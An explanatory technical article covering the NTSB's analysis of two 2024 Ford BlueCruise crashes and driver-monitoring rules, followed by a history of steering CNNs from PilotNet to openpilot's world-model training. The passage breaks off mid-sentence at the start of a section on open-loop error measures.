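On certain mapped motorways, BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph (129 km/h). A camera on top of the steering column tracks their gaze. Both crashes involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E, whose distraction rule, as the NTSB describes it, works roughly like this:

1. Assign the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, instrument panel, infotainment screen, side window or footwell. Only the windscreen counts as looking at the road.
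2. While the gaze is in any other zone, run a timer.
3. If the gaze returns to the windscreen for at least 0.2 seconds, set the timer to zero.
4. If the timer reaches 5 seconds, show a visual alert and sound a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, show only the visual alert there, and add the chime 3 seconds later.
5. If the driver still doesn't look up, add a continuous sound and a vibration or other touch signal, and finally brake the car to 10 km/h or to a stop.

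The 0.2-second minimum makes sense as a filter. At 30 frames a second it would equal six frames. If one frame could reset the timer and 1% of frames were falsely classified as "road", the timer would get through a five-second glance without a reset only 22% of the time. As evidence that the driver has taken in the traffic, however, 0.2 seconds on the windscreen is very weak. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert. (Ford's system requires a longer look after an alert for a glance at a distant place such as the floor, but Ford told investigators that such cases are unusual.)

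Euro NCAP has two limits. They are conditions for earning points in its safety rating, and a manufacturer may propose other ways to detect repeated glances. The standard version is:

1. If a single look away lasts 3 seconds, warn the driver. The July 2026 protocol lets the manufacturer choose a value between 3 and 4 seconds.
2. Add up all the time the driver has looked away during the last 30 seconds. If the total reaches 10 seconds, warn the driver.
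3. If the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds without interruption, set the total to zero.

With u(τ) equal to 1 when the driver is looking away at time τ and 0 otherwise, and r for the end of the last 2-second look at the road, the total at time t is

A(t) = ∫ u(τ) dτ, from the later of t − 30 and r, up to t

The 2-second figure comes from the NTSB's summary of the October 2025 protocol. In the July 2026 tests, laboratories use the reset time the manufacturer declares, so it may differ between cars. The total also has a loophole, because a driver who alternates 2.9 seconds on a screen with 2 seconds on the road never reaches either limit, despite looking away 59% of the time. A 2-second reset is still far stricter than Ford's rule, and it at least gives the driver a chance to notice a stopped car.

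Euro NCAP tries to limit unnecessary warnings by treating mirrors and instruments differently from other targets. It awards points for warning about a long look at the infotainment screen or the passenger's face. For a long look at a mirror, it awards points only if the car makes its collision warning, automatic braking or lane support more sensitive. A manufacturer that offers both the warnings and the increased sensitivity may let the driver suppress distraction warnings for the rest of the journey after acknowledging the first one, which leaves the more sensitive safety systems to make up for the missing warnings.

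### San Antonio: short looks at the road

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and neither its driver nor its safety systems braked or steered to avoid the collision. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

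The Ford's monitoring unit stored the driver's gaze zone five times a second for the last 5 seconds. The glance durations in the table come from the NTSB's analysis. The last two columns apply the two rules to that recording alone, with both counts starting at zero.

| Time before impact | Gaze | Ford's timer at the end | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Infotainment screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
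| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Infotainment screen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Infotainment screen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 s | Road | 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver looked away for 4.0 of the 5 seconds and at the road for 1.0. (An earlier passage in the same document gives a total of no more than 0.4 seconds on the road, which matches his longest single look.) Ford's system gave no alert during this period and classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each glance at the screen was shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to manufacturers designing in-car devices, so the danger came from the repeated glances.

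The driver's looks at the road were probably too short for him to recognise a stationary car that he did not expect. He told police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all". The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people briefly watched driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials.

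The recorded zones fit the driver's statement that he was following directions to a charging station. The monitoring camera took one picture, 2 seconds before impact, when, according to the gaze record, he was looking at the infotainment screen. In the picture, his head faces forward, turned slightly to the right, and his eyes appear partly or fully closed. He could have been glancing down, which lowers the eyelids, but he could also have been blinking. A system that relied only on head direction would probably have classified him as looking ahead.

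#### Would Euro NCAP's limits have produced a warning?

The last 5 seconds contain no 3-second glance and only 4.0 seconds of looking away in total, so on their own they would not have triggered a Euro NCAP warning either. But the recording may have missed the start of the first glance. If that glance began more than 6.6 seconds before impact, it lasted over 3 seconds and would have exceeded the single-glance limit.

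Data that the car sent to Ford cover a longer period in less detail. They show that the driver received an alert with a chime 29 seconds before impact and another 8 seconds before. Each followed at least 5 continuous seconds of looking away, or 8 if he was looking at the instrument panel. Under Euro NCAP's 3-second limit, both warnings would have come earlier, the second 10 to 13 seconds before impact instead of 8.

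The NTSB adds both of these glances to the final 4.0 seconds and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems to overstate the evidence. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so nearly all of the glance that caused it came before the 30-second period. Only about 10 seconds are certain: one from the end of that glance, five from the next and four from the final recording.

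The data do not show the driver's looks at the road in enough detail to tell whether Euro NCAP's running total would have reached 10 seconds, because a single 2-second look would have reset it. The table assumes that the driver looked away only when the data show he did, and that an alert does not reset the total.

| Unrecorded looks at the road of 2 seconds or more | Total reaches 10 s if each alert followed a 5-second glance | Total reaches 10 s if each followed an 8-second glance |
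|---|---|---|
| None | 8 s before impact | 14 s before impact |
| Between the two alerts only | Never (9.0 s at impact) | 2.6 s before impact |
| Between the alerts and again after the second | Never | Never |

In the middle row, if the driver had looked away for one more second between the second alert and the start of the gaze recording, the result would change from "never" to a warning just before impact. A warning at 2.6 seconds would have come when the Honda was 87 metres ahead. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to react, he would have had about 37 metres left, far too little to stop from 120 km/h.

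An earlier warning might not have prevented the crash. Ford's second alert came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead, far enough for an attentive driver to stop or change lanes. The Ford's driver later said he did not recall any alerts, and he was looking at the screen again within 3 seconds. The crash is therefore weak evidence that a 3-second timer would have saved the Honda's driver, but stronger evidence that Ford's system should not have started over after a 0.2-second look so soon after two alerts. A system that kept the earlier glances in its total could have escalated its response when the Ford's driver looked back at the screen.

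### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 72 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both of the other drivers died; one was standing outside his car and the other was getting out.

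The Ford's driver had received one distraction alert, 26 seconds before impact, and was looking towards the road again 3 seconds later. Throughout the last 5 seconds before impact, the monitoring unit recorded her gaze as "Front Windshield" and classified her as attentive with high confidence. Its picture from 2 seconds before impact shows her facing forward with both eyes open. At the top edge of the picture, her left hand is holding a dark object with a straight lower edge.

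The NTSB reconstructed the scene on 21 November 2024 at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, to find out whether that object could have been a phone she was reading. Investigators used another 2022 Mach-E, which was parked, and a driver 3 inches (8 cm) taller than the woman in the crash. They adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the picture from the crash, then positioned the driver's face, shoulders, forearms and hands to match the woman's. Ford simulated BlueCruise operation so investigators could read the gaze zone live on a screen.

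The driver looked at a series of points with no phone, then with a phone held horizontally or vertically. The phone measured 6 by 3 inches (15 by 8 cm), and in the vertical position only its lower edge was in the camera's view. Investigators placed markers 2.6 to 3.0 inches on either side of the windscreen zone's lower border to allow for the camera's stated maximum gaze error of 4.1°. The driver said "done" when he was looking at each point, and the investigators recorded the zone.

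| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Front Windshield | Front Windshield |
| Windscreen, left marker | Front Windshield | Front Windshield | Front Windshield |
| Windscreen, right marker | Front Windshield | Front Windshield | Front Windshield |
| Below the windscreen, left marker | Instruments | Alternated between Instruments and Front Windshield | Instruments |
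| Below the windscreen, right marker | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |

The markers show that the system could tell the windscreen from the area just below it. Its classification wavered only when the driver had to move his head a long way to see past the horizontal phone. The system correctly classified his gaze as "Instruments" when he looked at the bare top of the steering wheel, but classified it as "Front Windshield" when he looked at a phone held there in either position.

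The likely reason is that the phone rose above the wheel into the driver's line of sight to the road. A gaze estimate gives a direction but not the distance at which the eyes are focused. If E is the position of the eyes and g the direction of gaze, every point on the line

P(d) = E + d · g

fits the estimate equally well, whatever the distance d. The phone might be at 40 cm, the windscreen at 90 cm and the stopped car at 100 metres. Software that follows the line through a model of the car finds the windscreen, because the model contains no phone. The estimated direction can therefore be roughly right while the conclusion that the driver is watching the road is wrong. More accurate gaze estimation in the usual sense would not fix this.

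In principle, the eyes reveal how far away the driver is looking, because they turn inwards to focus on something close. For eyes 6.3 cm apart and a phone at 40 cm, each eye turns in by about 4.5°. That is barely more than the camera's stated maximum error of 4.1°, so a warning based on it would be unreliable. A camera near the mirror might capture the phone itself, and a network might learn to recognise phone use from the position of the hands. Ford's camera was behind the wheel, facing the driver, and could not capture what lay between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

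The reconstruction used one driver in a parked car, and investigators did not measure the exact angle of his gaze. The test shows that someone could read a phone in that position without getting a distraction alert, but not that the woman in Philadelphia was doing so. The NTSB considers phone use likely. She might instead have been looking past the object at the road while too impaired to react, which would produce the same gaze record.

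Euro NCAP's newer phone tests may not fully cover this case. The July 2026 protocol includes phones held towards either side at the top of the steering wheel, in front of the instruments, and in view of the windscreen, but for the windscreen it excludes the central part of the driver's horizontal field of view. A phone held straight ahead, where it covers the road, seems to fall within that exclusion.

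### Why the cars did not stop either

Better driver monitoring would have given these drivers another chance to react, but other safeguards in the cars also failed to act. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that adjusts speed to the traffic, ignores stationary vehicles, meaning those its sensors have never classified as moving. Ford told investigators it chose this limit because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. This is another trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. Both cars were travelling above 65 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed them down even after a correct detection.

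Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, has no such speed limit for vehicles ahead, but it needs a very confident detection from the camera and radar together. In Philadelphia, the combined sensors first detected the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. They had tracked another car until 1.8 seconds before impact. That car had probably just swerved around the Elantra, which left the Ford driver less time to see it too. In San Antonio, the emergency braking system recorded no request to brake. The unit that would have stored the camera images and detections saved nothing from the crash, possibly because it lost power.

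Under Euro NCAP's tests, a glance away of a second or less should make the car's collision warning or braking respond earlier. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of collision systems to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark, which weakens the case for relying on this measure. Two of the San Antonio driver's final glances lasted longer than a second, but a car cannot respond earlier to an obstacle it has not detected. In Philadelphia the monitoring system classified the driver as attentive, so it would not have made the collision systems more sensitive.

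Neither crash shows that a CNN misread an image. In San Antonio the recorded gaze zones match the driver's account, and in Philadelphia the gaze direction was plausible. The failures were in the reset rule and in treating a gaze towards the windscreen as attention to the road. For road sensing, the records contain the combined sensor output but not how any network processed the camera image, so they can't be used to distinguish a misread image from a weak radar signal or a cautious rule for combining camera and radar data.

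### Other causes and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the Ford driver's distraction, likely by the navigation display, due to overreliance on the automation. It lists the Ford's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the centre lane as contributing factors. The Honda driver's impairment may explain why he had stopped there. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

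The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with likely phone use and overreliance on BlueCruise. Speed also contributed. If no other car blocked the view, the driver could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. BlueCruise could operate in roadworks with the function that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit turned off. Even with that function on, drivers could set it to exceed the limit by 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph here.

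The Mach-E's monitoring system was not designed to recognise impairment or drowsiness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on the driver's own steering, so it provided no check on the impaired driver in Philadelphia while BlueCruise was steering.

In the CNN article *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes Ford's response of 31 March 2026. A spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", and Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously. That finding is compatible with the criticism of the timer, because the 0.2-second reset worked as Ford had designed it. The NTSB credits Ford with using a camera instead of relying only on steering-wheel torque, and with limiting hands-free driving to suitable roads.

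### What the investigators want changed

The NTSB recommends that Ford's new cars warn drivers about short distractions that add up over time, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and time their alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away from the road. It also recommends tighter limits on speeding and automatic emergency braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

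Adding up short distractions should be the easiest of the monitoring changes, because the San Antonio car already recorded the glances the system would need to count. It would also produce more warnings, including some for drivers checking their mirrors in heavy traffic. Detecting a phone held in the driver's line of sight to the road is harder and may require another camera or moving the existing one. The recommendations to Ford apply to new vehicles, so following them would not necessarily change the Mach-Es already on the road.

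The investigators want the regulator NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have the same three monitoring functions, to record system status, alerts and faults, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the investigators. They also ask the US Department of Transportation for Level 2 design guidelines, including maximum speeds that match what the systems can handle, and repeat an earlier call for all new cars to detect alcohol impairment.

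These recommendations are not binding. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days, by 13 July. In a statement on 31 March, Ford had committed only to considering the changes.

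## How a network learns to predict the steering angle

PilotNet, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016, is the standard research example of a steering CNN. It takes one image of the road and outputs a single steering value. NVIDIA trained it by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to reproduce the action a human driver took when each image was recorded.

### From ALVINN to PilotNet

Behaviour cloning for cars dates from 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle on public roads. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recount in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that ALVINN had only 30 hidden units and combined low-resolution images with coarse readings from a range finder. Each unit took its input from the whole image instead of a small patch, so ALVINN was not a CNN.

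In 2003 the US military research agency DARPA funded a six-month project called DAVE. Yann LeCun, Urs Muller and others trained a CNN to drive a radio-controlled car half a metre long across a littered construction site. The car crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings and tended to drive towards a low sun. Muller and his colleague Beat Flepp joined NVIDIA in 2015 and tried the method on full-size cars. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the result, DAVE-2, which NVIDIA later renamed PilotNet.

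### PilotNet layer by layer

PilotNet takes an image 200 pixels wide and 66 high, with one channel for brightness and two for colour. A fixed first step rescales the pixel values. The rescaled image then passes through five convolutional layers and several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

Each filter in the first convolutional layer covers 5 × 5 pixels in three channels, so it has 75 weights and one bias. The layer has 24 filters, which gives

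24 × (5 × 5 × 3 + 1) = 1,824 parameters

The filters move two pixels at a time and the image has no added border, so the feature maps are ⌊(200 − 5) / 2⌋ + 1 = 98 values wide and 31 high, by the formula from Dumoulin and Visin. The same formula gives the rest of the table.

| Layer | Filter and stride | Output (maps × height × width) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 24 × 31 × 98 | 1,824 |
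| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 36 × 14 × 47 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 48 × 5 × 22 | 43,248 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 64 × 3 × 20 | 27,712 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 64 × 1 × 18 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected 1 | – | 100 | 115,300 |
| Fully connected 2 | – | 50 | 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | – | 10 | 510 |
| Output | – | 1 | 11 |
| **Total** | | | **252,219** |

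The total agrees with the 250,000 parameters that Bojarski and colleagues published in 2016. They also report 27 million connections, far more than the number of parameters because each filter's weights apply at every position in the image. Counting one connection per multiplication gives 26.9 million.

The last convolutional layer has a single row of 18 positions. Each position depends on a patch of 61 × 61 pixels, nearly the full height of the image, so the row runs across the road from left to right. The first fully connected layer takes the 64 values at each position, 1,152 in all, and holds almost half of the network's parameters. NVIDIA designed the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the steering controller, but training adjusts all of them together, so the two functions may not be cleanly separated.

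### The training target

The network outputs 1/r, where r is the radius of the car's turn in metres. This value is 0.01 for a bend with a radius of 100 m and 0.001 for a gentler bend with a radius of 1,000 m. On a straight road r is infinite but 1/r is zero, so 1/r changes smoothly from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive).

The same value of 1/r also suits different cars. In a car whose axles are 2.8 m apart, the front wheels must turn about 1.6° to follow the 100 m bend. The driver must turn the steering wheel 24° if it turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, or 19° if it turns 12 times as far. A network trained on steering-wheel angles from a car with a ratio of 15 would steer a car with a ratio of 12 too sharply.

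Training minimises the mean squared error between the network's output and the recorded 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A constant error of 0.001 in 1/r moves the car sideways by about ½ × 0.001 × 30² = 0.45 m over 30 m. The loss for this error is the same whether the lane beside the car is empty or has a lorry in it.

By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night, in sun, rain, fog and snow. They kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and sampled ten frames a second because frames closer together are nearly identical. Because most driving is on straight road, they raised the share of frames from curves. Otherwise the network could have achieved a low loss by steering straight nearly everywhere.

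### Side cameras and shifted images

Careful drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back to the centre. A network trained only on such recordings can drift off the road as its small errors accumulate.

NVIDIA's solution was to film the road with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left camera's image looks like the view from the centre camera of a car that is too far left, so the team paired it with a steering command towards the right. Software shifted and rotated the images by random amounts to simulate other positions, with twice the spread that the team had measured in human driving. The steering command for each altered image had to bring the car back to the correct position and direction within two seconds.

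Suppose the car is 0.5 m left of the centre of a straight road at 72 km/h. In two seconds it travels 40 m. If it steers right for 20 m and then equally sharply left for 20 m, it ends up parallel to the road again, having moved 20² / r metres sideways. It therefore needs

1/r = 0.5 / 20² = 0.00125

The human driver's recorded value at that moment was zero, but the training example pairs the shifted image with 0.00125, a gentle right turn with a radius of 800 m.

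An early field test showed why the rotated images matter. Before NVIDIA had a car that a computer could steer, the team tested the network in a small wheeled robot on a bicycle path. Bojarski and colleagues (2020) report that the robot followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They suspected that the network had learned to recover from a sideways shift but not from pointing in the wrong direction. After they added rotated images to the training data, the robot stayed on the path.

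The shifted images are approximations because the software assumes that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground, which distorts lamp posts, parked cars and trees. In 2016 the team thought that these distortions did little harm to training, but three years later they caused a serious problem.

### When two good choices average to a bad one

Squared error favours averages, which matters when drivers pass an obstacle, as it did at the fork in the road earlier. Suppose a van 2 m wide has broken down in the middle of a wide, unmarked road, 30 m ahead of a car 1.8 m wide. The car must move at least 1.9 m to one side to pass. Human drivers turn left or right with a 1/r of 0.005, which moves them 2.25 m sideways by the time they reach the van.

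If a share q of them pass on the right, the expected loss of a prediction ŷ is

L(ŷ) = q · (ŷ − 0.005)² + (1 − q) · (ŷ + 0.005)²

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, at ŷ = (2q − 1) × 0.005, which is the average of the drivers' choices.

| Drivers who pass on the right | Prediction with the lowest loss | Sideways movement at the van | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 m | Hits the van head-on |
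| 70% | 0.002 | 0.90 m | Hits the van |
| 95% | 0.0045 | 2.03 m | Passes with 13 cm to spare |

In the first row, steering straight at the van has an average loss of 0.000025, while passing it on either side has an average loss of 0.00005, so training favours the collision. More recordings of the same kind would not help, since they would only make the average more exact.

This happens only where the image doesn't determine which way to steer. If oncoming traffic blocks the left side, all the drivers go right and the network can learn to do so too. NVIDIA removed lane changes and turns from the training data, which also removed many of the ambiguous cases but left the network with no examples of those manoeuvres.

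### The road test and the autonomy score

Before road tests, the team ran each network in a simulator built from about three hours of recorded driving. The simulator shifted each recorded image to match where the network's steering would have taken the car. If the simulated car strayed more than 1 m from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The score was

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 s / elapsed time in seconds) × 100%

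Each intervention counts as six seconds, the assumed time for a human to take over, recentre the car and switch the system back on. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore give a score of 90%.

On the road, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another. On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. It also drove 10 miles (16 km) on the Garden State Parkway, a motorway, without an intervention. The car's ordinary adaptive cruise control controlled the speed, and a safety driver was ready to take over.

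If each intervention takes six seconds, a score of 98% means one intervention every five minutes, while 99.9% means one every 100 minutes. Most of the difference between a poor system and a fairly good one therefore lies in the last two percentage points.

The simulator's score also does not reflect how dangerous each mistake was. A car 1.9 m wide in the centre of a 3 m lane has 55 cm to spare on each side, so it could be 45 cm into the next lane before the simulator counted a mistake. This could be fatal if a lorry were alongside, but would be harmless on an empty road. The score also does not measure jerky steering, how the car handles junctions, or whether a human would notice the mistake in time.

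The 16 km drive without an intervention is also weak evidence. Bojarski and colleagues later reported that early PilotNet averaged about 10 km between failures on the same motorway. If failures came at random at that rate, the probability of a 16 km drive without one would be e^(−1.6), or about 20%.

### What PilotNet uses in the image

NVIDIA trained PilotNet without telling it what a lane or a kerb was, so the team checked which parts of the image it had learned to use. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, made saliency maps, a kind of attribution map. Their method has three steps:

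1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge the average from the last layer to the size of the layer before it, and multiply the two.
3. Repeat this back to the input image.

A region stays bright in the map only if it produced strong responses in every layer. The maps highlighted lane markings, the bottom edges of parked cars and, on a road without markings, the border between grass and tarmac. They did not highlight the lines of a pedestrian crossing, which run across the direction of travel. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, a type the team believed was absent from the training data.

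The maps look sensible, but the method that produces them never uses the fully connected layers, so a feature could be bright even if it had little effect on the steering. To check for this, the team moved the highlighted regions sideways in 200 images while keeping the rest still. PilotNet's steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, and much less when they moved only the background.

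This experiment is better evidence than the maps alone, but the team first enlarged the highlighted regions by 30 pixels. If they did this on the 66-pixel-high input, even a single highlighted pixel would become a patch 61 pixels across. The "salient" part may then have covered much of the road, so it would be unsurprising that moving it changed the steering. The experiment is good evidence that the steering did not depend mainly on distant background, but weaker evidence that it depended on particular objects.

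#### A network that steered by the distortions

In 2019, newer versions of PilotNet scored higher and higher in the simulator while their driving on real roads became less stable. Bojarski and colleagues traced this to the shifted images. Shifting an image distorts lamp posts and other upright objects, and the distortion depends on the size of the shift. A network can therefore predict the steering angle from the distortions instead of the road. This also worked in the simulator, which created its images in the same way, but a real camera produces no such distortions.

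To measure the effect, the team recorded the same motorway twice, once driving near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that follows the road should stay in the centre of the lane in both simulations, while one that follows the distortions will copy the human. With y_L and y_R for the network's average distance from the centre in the two simulations, ȳ for their mean, and h_L and h_R for the human's distances, the score is

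½ · |(y_L − ȳ) / h_L + (y_R − ȳ) / h_R| × 100%

The score measures how much of the human driver's sideways movement the network reproduces. If the human drove 1 m to the left and then 1 m to the right, and the network drifted 0.5 m each way, the score is 50%. Networks trained on the human's path often scored above 50%. By 2020, the PilotNet team had replaced that path as the training target with the centre line between lane edges marked by people. Scores fell below 5%, and the networks drove well on the road.

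### From an angle to a path

By 2020 the network's output had also changed. Bojarski and colleagues explain that a single steering command does not determine a real car's path, which also depends on the road surface, its sideways slope and the car's dynamics. The command also doesn't show where the car is meant to go next, and it is hard to combine with obstacle detection.

The new PilotNet instead returned a trajectory of 100 points, one metre apart, for a separate controller to follow. It had seven such outputs: one for staying in the lane, four for the two halves of a lane change to the left or right, and two for taking the left or right branch where the road splits. A navigation system chose among them. Separate outputs remove the ambiguity at a planned fork, because the network no longer has to produce one trajectory for both branches. They would help less with the broken-down van, since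 drivers could pass it on either side without having chosen a route in advance.

The network's first fully connected layer alone had 2.6 million weights, ten times as many as the whole 2016 network. The input had twice the horizontal and eight times the vertical resolution near the horizon. This higher resolution increased computation by 70% and the average distance between failures in simulation by about 50%.

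The team put the average distance between human takeovers on motorways at about 500 km, compared with 10 km for the early version. On one trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 km, the car needed one motorway intervention, despite heavy rain and some night driving. These are NVIDIA's own figures, and they exclude places where motorways split or merge. The improvement would barely change the score under the old autonomy formula, which gives 99.97% for one six-second intervention every 500 km at 100 km/h.

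#### Adding earlier frames

Both versions of PilotNet worked from one image at a time. A single image doesn't show how fast the car is turning or whether the car ahead is getting closer. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes one early solution, the C-LSTM, which passes the output of a CNN to a network with a memory of earlier frames. Transformers are now often used to combine information across frames.

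Giving a network recent steering angles as input is riskier than giving it earlier images. In recorded driving, the steering angle usually barely changes in a tenth of a second, so a network can achieve a low loss by copying the last value. *Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car* (2019) describes a student racing car with a modified PilotNet. When the team added speed, throttle, brakes and previous steering to the input, the network overfitted the training data, and it drove better without these additional inputs.

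openpilot does feed its network the curvature it last predicted (curvature is another name for 1/r). According to *openpilot 0.9.7*, release notes from comma.ai, this made the steering smoother and more precise in curves. A likely reason for the different result is that openpilot's network trains on the consequences of its own steering, where copying an earlier mistake makes the next target harder to match.

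### openpilot and learned simulators

openpilot's network used to predict the path a human would take, and a separate planner worked out how to steer the car onto it. *openpilot 0.10*, the notes for a 2025 release, explains that the planner needed careful tuning. Since version 0.9.6 the network has output the desired curvature itself, the same quantity as the first PilotNet, although it reaches it very differently.

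The network described by Goff and colleagues, which has FastViT and transformer stages, takes images from a wide and a narrow road camera. It outputs the curvature, the acceleration, a planned trajectory, and lane lines that are used only for display.

The plan's five alternatives can keep a left and a right option apart, but the curvature that steers the car is still a single number. Its loss depends on the absolute error instead of the squared error:

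L = |y − ŷ| / b + ln(2b)

Here b is the network's estimate of its own typical error. For any fixed b, the prediction with the lowest loss is the median of the targets rather than the mean. If 70% of drivers pass the van on the right, the median is a full turn to the right, which clears the van. But with an exact 50/50 split, every angle between the two turns, including straight ahead, has the same loss.

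#### Training on the network's own mistakes

Instead of using side cameras, comma.ai trains the network in a simulator, so that training includes the situations the network's own steering leads to. An earlier simulator moved the camera's viewpoint within recorded scenes, using an estimate of the distance to each pixel instead of NVIDIA's flat-ground assumption. It worked for movements of up to about 4 m but produced false lighting at night, and other cars could not react to the simulated one. The distortions also revealed how far the viewpoint had moved, as they had at NVIDIA. To make the distortions harder for the network to exploit, Goff and colleagues added noise that limited FastViT's output to about 700 bits of information.

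The newer simulator is a world model, a neural network that generates the next road image from earlier images and the car's movement. Training runs as follows:

1. The world model receives about two seconds of recorded driving and one second from later in the same recording.
2. The driving network chooses a curvature and an acceleration.
3. A model of the car turns these into a movement, with random delays and steering errors.
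4. The world model generates the image the camera would record after that movement.
5. The world model also works out a path from the car's present position to the one in the later recording. The first action on that path becomes the target.
6. Training adjusts the driving network towards the target, and the cycle repeats from the new position.

The later recording in step 1 gives the simulated car a position to return to. Without it, the world model would be as likely to continue a drift as to correct it. The side cameras let the network learn to recover from a few fixed positions, whereas this method gives it a target after every mistake it makes in the simulator.

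*openpilot 0.11*, the notes for a 2026 release, presents the first openpilot network whose simulated images and targets both come from a world model. The world model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving, about 580 times as much as PilotNet's 72 hours. It uses five frames for each second of driving and generates 12.2 frames a second on one graphics processor, so it runs about 2.4 times as fast as real time. The random errors in step 3 now build up from zero, a change that *openpilot 0.10.3* calls necessary for this kind of simulation.

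comma.ai expects that a driving network much smaller than its simulator will not be able to exploit the simulator's flaws. That is plausible, but the release notes give no measurement comparable to NVIDIA's two-lane-edge test. The generated images are also imperfect. When Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways movement of 0.5 m in a 2025 version, the generated video showed a somewhat smaller one. A network trained on it may therefore learn to correct smaller errors than intended.

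In 2025, Goff and colleagues compared networks trained in the two simulators. They tested both in MetaDrive, a third simulator that neither had trained in.

| Test | Viewpoint simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Share of distance users drove with openpilot on | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The last row comes from about two months of driving by 500 users. It shows that people found both networks useful enough to leave on for half of their driving, but it doesn't measure how often the networks made mistakes. Road type and habit also affect how much people use such a system. The simulator tests cover only steering, not stopping for an obstacle. Stopping is a separate concern. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US regulator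 is investigating five crashes into stopped vehicles.

### Where small CNNs are still used

Judging by published designs, small steering CNNs are now used mainly for research, teaching and testing. A PilotNet-style network has only about 250,000 parameters, so a research group can easily retrain it many times, changing only the weather in the images or the loss function each time. Its errors are also easy to measure because it has a single output.

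The original PilotNet design often needs changes, even for research. The student racing team's unmodified version kept the car on a simulated track for only 20 seconds. A full lap took 11 minutes at no more than about 25 km/h. A steering CNN can also help test another driving system without controlling the car. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* mentions one that researchers trained on over 420 hours of road driving to evaluate Tesla's Autopilot.

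## Why low error on recorded images does not ensure lane keeping

Researchers can test a steering network cheaply by running it on recorded drives and comparing its predictions with the human driver's steering. In this open-loop evaluation, the predictions do not move the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the network steers a car in a simulator or on a road, so each steering command affects the next image. A network can have very low open-loop error and still leave the lane when it drives.

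### Measures of error

The mean absolute error (MAE) over N frames is

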